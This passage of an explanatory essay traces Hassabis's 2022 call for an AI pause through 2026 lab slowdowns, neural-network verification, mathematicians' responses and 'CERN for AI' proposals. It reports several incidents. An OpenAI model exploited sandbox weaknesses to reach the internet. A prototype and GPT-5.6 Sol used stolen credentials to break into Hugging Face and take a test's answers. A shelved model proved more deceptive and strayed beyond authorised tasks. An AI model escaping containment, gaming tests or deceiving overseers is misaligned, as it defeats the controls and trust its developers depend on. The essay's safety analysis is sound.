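| January | Hassabis favours a pause that everyone joins | Statement |
| June | US government freezes Anthropic's most powerful models | Delayed release, on government orders |
| June–July | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at first | Delayed release, under government pressure |
| June–August | Google misses release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro | Delayed release, for performance |
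| July | Hassabis proposes the Standards Body | Statement |
| July | OpenAI discloses that it suspended deployment of an internal model | Delayed release, for safety |
| July | OpenAI shuts down a research prototype | Pause, but of one model |
| July | AI workers publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement |
| September | Hassabis supports the direction of Amodei's slowdown proposal | Statement |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed release, for safety |
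| September | Companies sign the White House Accord | Statement |
| November | OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases | Slowdown of releases |

OpenAI came closest to a pause when it suspended deployment of the internal model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. In one test, the model was told to post its results on GitHub, but it was working in a sandbox, a closed environment without general internet access. Kahn reports that it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox until it could post them. OpenAI then developed safeguards that monitor an agent's behaviour over a whole task, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. The company stopped to study an alarming system, much as Hassabis had imagined, but it suspended only the use of that model and kept building others.

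In a more serious incident, the prototype that OpenAI later shut down worked with GPT-5.6 Sol to break out of a test environment. The two models used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to a test they were being given. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These were sensible containment measures, but they fit poorly with Hassabis's proposal, whose purpose was to study such systems in minute detail.

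OpenAI had also pledged that if a model reached the "critical" risk level in its safety policy, it would pause development until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have met that threshold (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but OpenAI had not confirmed this. A company that writes its own condition for pausing also decides whether it has been met, which is one argument for giving that decision to an outside body.

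The break-in alarmed people across the industry. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later.

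Without a neutral way to check that rivals have slowed down, a company that slows first risks losing ground to less careful ones, and many people expect that China would gain from any American pause. The signatories therefore wanted international tools to verify a slowdown. Some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, with inspections and limits on both sides.

Amodei went further in September and proposed a slowdown. Hassabis, by then no longer chief executive, wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The post is consistent with his 2022 promise to advocate a pause, though a slowdown is a weaker measure and Amodei proposed it first.

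Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Shelving it was a real sacrifice for safety in a competitive market, but it did not stop OpenAI from making its models more capable, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also wrote that November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

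Google's best-documented delay, of Gemini 3.5 Pro, had a different cause. Google announced the model in May, promised it for June and had not released it by early August. Nolan reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, and Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the model was not yet good enough on some coding tests. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 while 3.5 Pro was unfinished, and by late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon.

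## The gathering: scientists and mathematicians working on safety

Hassabis wanted mathematicians to help prove things about AI systems, so that developers would know the limits of what they had built. People can already prove such things about very small systems.

### What a proof can show

Modern AI systems are neural networks, made of simple units called neurons that pass numbers to one another in layers. Take a single neuron that turns two inputs, *a* and *b*, into an output *y*:

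*y* = max(0, 2*a* − *b* + 0.5)

The neuron doubles *a*, subtracts *b* and adds 0.5. If the result is negative, it outputs 0 instead. Suppose *a* is always between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when *a* is as small and *b* as large as possible, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. It is highest in the opposite case, at 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. So the output always lies between 1.0 and 1.6. If an engineer needs it to stay below 2, this proves that it does for every permitted input. Testing inputs one by one could not prove this, because there are infinitely many.

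The computed range can become too wide at the next layer. Suppose a second neuron is *q* = max(0, 2*a* − *b* + 0.3), which by the same reasoning lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and the network's final output is *y* − *q*. The two neurons always differ by exactly 0.2, so the true output never changes. But a method that carries forward only the two ranges must include the cases where *y* is at its lowest while *q* is at its highest, and the reverse, so it gives an output range of −0.4 to 0.8. This range is correct but nearly useless, and the excess width tends to grow with every further layer.

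More careful methods keep track of how neurons vary together. An exact answer may require checking every combination of zero and nonzero neurons, and *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some software can rule out most combinations without checking each one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used such software to prove properties of networks with 300 neurons each, designed to help drones avoid collisions. Frontier models are far larger, with many billions of adjustable numbers.

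A second problem, which unlimited computing power would not solve, is that nobody has an exact definition of "safe". For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can specify which advice would be wrong at a given distance and speed. They have no comparable formula for "never helps anyone build a weapon", because whether a paragraph of chemistry helps depends on who reads it and what they already know. They could prove something narrower, such as that a model never issues a certain command, but the proof would cover only the dangers they had listed. The OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox found weaknesses nobody had listed.

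By February 2024, Hassabis had lowered his hopes for proof. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what he would want before letting a model improve itself: "Ideally formal proofs, but it's going to be hard for these types of systems". Without proofs, he wanted at least "empirical bounds", meaning limits on what the systems could do, found by testing. He considered tests for deception the most important, because an honest system could help explain itself, much as a chess grandmaster can explain a move that Hassabis would have missed. He also wanted secure sandboxes for experiments and said that if a model did something forbidden and lied about it, developers should ideally pause until they knew why.

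Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, thought these ideas would help a little but called them a "grab bag" rather than a solution. They are also mostly work for experimenters, which weakens the case for bringing in mathematicians first.

### Research on proof and its funding

One way around both problems is to prove things about what an AI produces without explaining the AI itself. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, set out a version of this for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. The approach combines scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. For example, an engineer might write a mathematical model of an electricity grid and a list of things that must never happen to it. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that none of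 those things can happen in the model. ARIA budgeted £59 million for its programme on this, Safeguarded AI.

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar case for software in *Provably Safe AI*. He proposes that an AI write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Both may be too long for anyone to read, but a checker of about 300 lines of code can confirm that the proof is valid, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A year earlier, AI systems had succeeded 68% of the time at the simpler task of proving that existing code met its specification, and Tegmark said they were getting much better.

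They have presumably improved a great deal since, given that an AI helped write a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hassabis imagined Tao proving theorems about AI systems, but AI can now do much of the proving, so mathematicians may be needed more for deciding exactly what to prove.

Any such proof still depends on how well its assumptions fit the world. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that real transistors are not mathematically perfect. A program can sometimes change computer memory without writing to it, which a proof about ideal memory would rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, do not demand a proof of safety because they consider that standard impossible to meet in real life.

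In August 2026, ARIA folded Mathematics for Safe AI, until then one of its main research areas, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The broader area still includes work on provable safety for AI, but ARIA no longer has a separate area for it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has spread its money more widely. Irving (2025), its chief scientist, announced more than £15 million for research on alignment and control through its Alignment Project, with contributions from other governments, companies and philanthropists. He wanted independent ideas from outside the field, and the project invited cognitive scientists and neuroscientists to apply. This resembles Hassabis's gathering, except that researchers apply for grants instead of being called in because they are famous.

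Some mathematicians are also working on the "minute detail" half of Hassabis's proposal. At a series of talks that the University of Sydney hosted in November 2025, one speaker hypothesised that a network's internal workings leave traces in the geometry that describes how much its predictions change as its internal numbers change. If so, mathematicians could in principle use this geometry to see how a network computes its answers, and even to favour some ways of computing them over others. The theory is at an early stage and is far from providing a guarantee about a frontier model.

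### Tao's response

Tao does not appear to have replied publicly to Hassabis's request. The blogger Scott Alexander, who mentioned it in a round-up of links, wrote that there was "no sign Tao is interested", but Tao may have replied in private.

Tao has since spoken and written often about AI, mostly about its effect on mathematics. He discussed the subject with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, at an event that OpenAI (2026) posted in March. The same month, Klowden and Tao (2026) published an essay on AI and human thought, which mentions an "existential threat" only in passing. Tao also endorsed the Leiden Declaration on the values of mathematics, which more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed by the time Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. In July he lectured on the goals of mathematics at the field's main congress, as the Simons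 Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes.

According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao told New Scientist that mathematicians should come together to reimagine their profession because it faced its most serious threat in over a century.

Tao came closest to Hassabis's concern on 16 September 2026, when 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Green (2026) argued that mathematicians could see for themselves, perhaps more clearly than other scientists, that the speed of AI development was very worrying. Tao, who is also a Fellow, was ineligible to sign because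 of his collaborations with the AI industry, but he added a note supporting the letter. He now shares the worry publicly, though that falls short of dropping his other work for it.

### The Fields Medallists' statement

Five days earlier, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). "Misalignment" here refers to a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, whereas in AI safety it usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

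The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to companies using these problems as benchmarks. A famous problem is valuable mostly because solving it used to require new understanding, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching to students. Companies rush to announce solutions, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. If answers come faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics could lose the understanding they were supposed to bring.

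On safety, the medallists say only that they see the conflict as part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and the whole of society. They explain this as a danger that people will lose sight of what their work was for. The declaration contains nothing about extinction or AI systems escaping human control. The medallists do not ask for a pause, offer to work on safety, or ask others to do so. They call for companies and society to address the issues urgently, and say the outcome depends largely on "the humans in control of this new technology".

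*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the statement's objections would look weaker over time. He argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have changed before, and that a community of mathematicians could interpret what an AI produces.

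The declaration shows that leading mathematicians can organise quickly over AI, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for the purpose Hassabis had in mind.

### A mathematician who did change course

Jacob Tsimerman did roughly what Hassabis had wanted Tao to do. In July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he considered AI safety the most important issue of the time and thought an AI lab was the best place to work on it. He wanted to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI, according to Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*. He had already written a paper with Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone. The move drew harsh criticism, according to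 Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*.

In September, Tsimerman launched the US-based Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, describes its aim as developing "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks. This is close to what the proof problem still lacks, since a risk needs an exact definition before anyone can measure it or prove a limit on it.

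Tim Gowers, another Fields Medallist, joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is no expert and agreed to join partly because he did not know how worried to be. He argues that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1% is an illustration, and nobody knows how much mathematicians could achieve.

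Gowers also reports that Tsimerman readily admits a treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman has started work without the pause Hassabis had in mind. One of his reasons, which Hassabis did not foresee in 2022, was that he no longer saw much future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. More mathematicians may move into safety work for this reason than because of appeals to duty.

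### CERN for AI

Hassabis's idea of the gathering shifted from a group of leading scientists to an institution. In his conversation with Patel, he said AGI was too important for any one company or even one industry, and he wanted governments, academics and civil society involved, ideally with discussion at UN level. When Fry interviewed him again later in 2024, he said a "CERN for AI" was still the best path for the last few years before AGI. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states, most of them European, fund and run together.

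By February 2025, Hassabis was more pessimistic about the politics. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach. The US and the UK had just refused to sign a statement at the AI summit in Paris.

Hassabis gave his fullest account in a 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. He introduced the idea with "it would have been great", treating it as an opportunity the world had already missed. In his "ideal world", he said, the best scientists would work together in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and make sure they understood each step before AGI. This would take "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". In May 2026 he forecast AGI for around 2030, so the delay would move it to between 2040 and 2050. In the meantime, people would benefit from narrow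 systems such as AlphaFold, which do one job and are not steps towards general intelligence.

Unlike the 2022 proposal, which called for a pause, an AI version of CERN would have scientists keep building, slowly and together. This would end the race between labs if every serious competitor joined. If one stayed out, the members would face the same choice as a lab that pauses alone. CERN's physicists did not have this problem because no company was competing with them to find the Higgs boson.

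### The nearest existing bodies

Several existing bodies do part of what Hassabis described, but none does all of it. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, published in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Both groups assess other people's research.

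A third group of scientists met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on what safety researchers should work on. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists specification (defining what a system is for) and verification (checking that it works as specified) as separate research areas. The planning committee included members from Tsinghua, Berkeley and MIT, so scientists from China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, can at least agree on an agenda.

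Hassabis helped start the DeepMind Institute, which launched on 16 September 2026. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) names its directors as Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The institute is a platform for essays, whose writers do not speak for Google. The first essays included one on economic policy, one on utopianism, and Hassabis's proposal for a Standards Body. In another, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, so they can watch it for scheming and deception. The essays span the broad mix of disciplines that Hassabis had wanted for questions of value, but so far the institute's members write about AGI instead of analysing a system together.

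| Body | Members | Task | Access to frontier models | Link to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's 2022 gathering | The world's best scientists, especially mathematicians | Analyse near-AGI systems and perhaps prove their limits | Full, by implication | Works during one |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Summarise evidence for governments | No special right | None |
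| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess evidence for UN members | No special right | None |
| Singapore Consensus | AI researchers from several countries | Agree on research priorities | Not needed for the task | None |
| MAISI | Mathematicians | Put numbers on AI risks | Unclear | None, though its founder thinks a treaty would do more |
| DeepMind Institute | Authors from Google and outside | Publish essays on AGI | Google's staff have it through their jobs | Hassabis's essay raises a possible slowdown |

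The largest gap is access to companies' models. The two official bodies have wide membership but no right to inspect a model's inner workings, and most people who can do so work for the company that built it. Hassabis's proposal needed independent experts with full access, and a rival lab would have good commercial reasons to refuse it.

### Whether to start earlier

The LessWrong commenter who asked why this work should wait for the gray zone added that AGI might be less than a decade away, and that starting early might get the work done even if most of the famous scientists and mathematicians never joined.

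The best argument for waiting, which follows from Hassabis's view of AI as an engineering science, is that the most important systems did not exist yet. A detailed analysis of a 2022 language model might have been little help in understanding a 2026 model that works for hours on its own. A second argument, clear in hindsight, is that AI systems can now find proofs that would have taken mathematicians years, so a top mathematician who had spent 2022 to 2026 proving results about small networks by hand might regret it.

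But this reply applies only to work that depends on a particular system or that AI can now do with little effort. Much of the rest could have begun in 2022. Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Wiblin in December 2025 that researchers could already make progress on the underlying problems, such as understanding how a model works internally and supervising systems more capable than people. Even with better AI, people would still have to define a safe system and agree on the definition.

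By 2024, Hassabis had largely conceded that safety work shouldn't wait for a pause. He told Patel that researchers had to develop the right tests in the next few years, before systems capable of rapid self-improvement arrived. He was also encouraging friends in computational neuroscience to apply their methods to large AI models.
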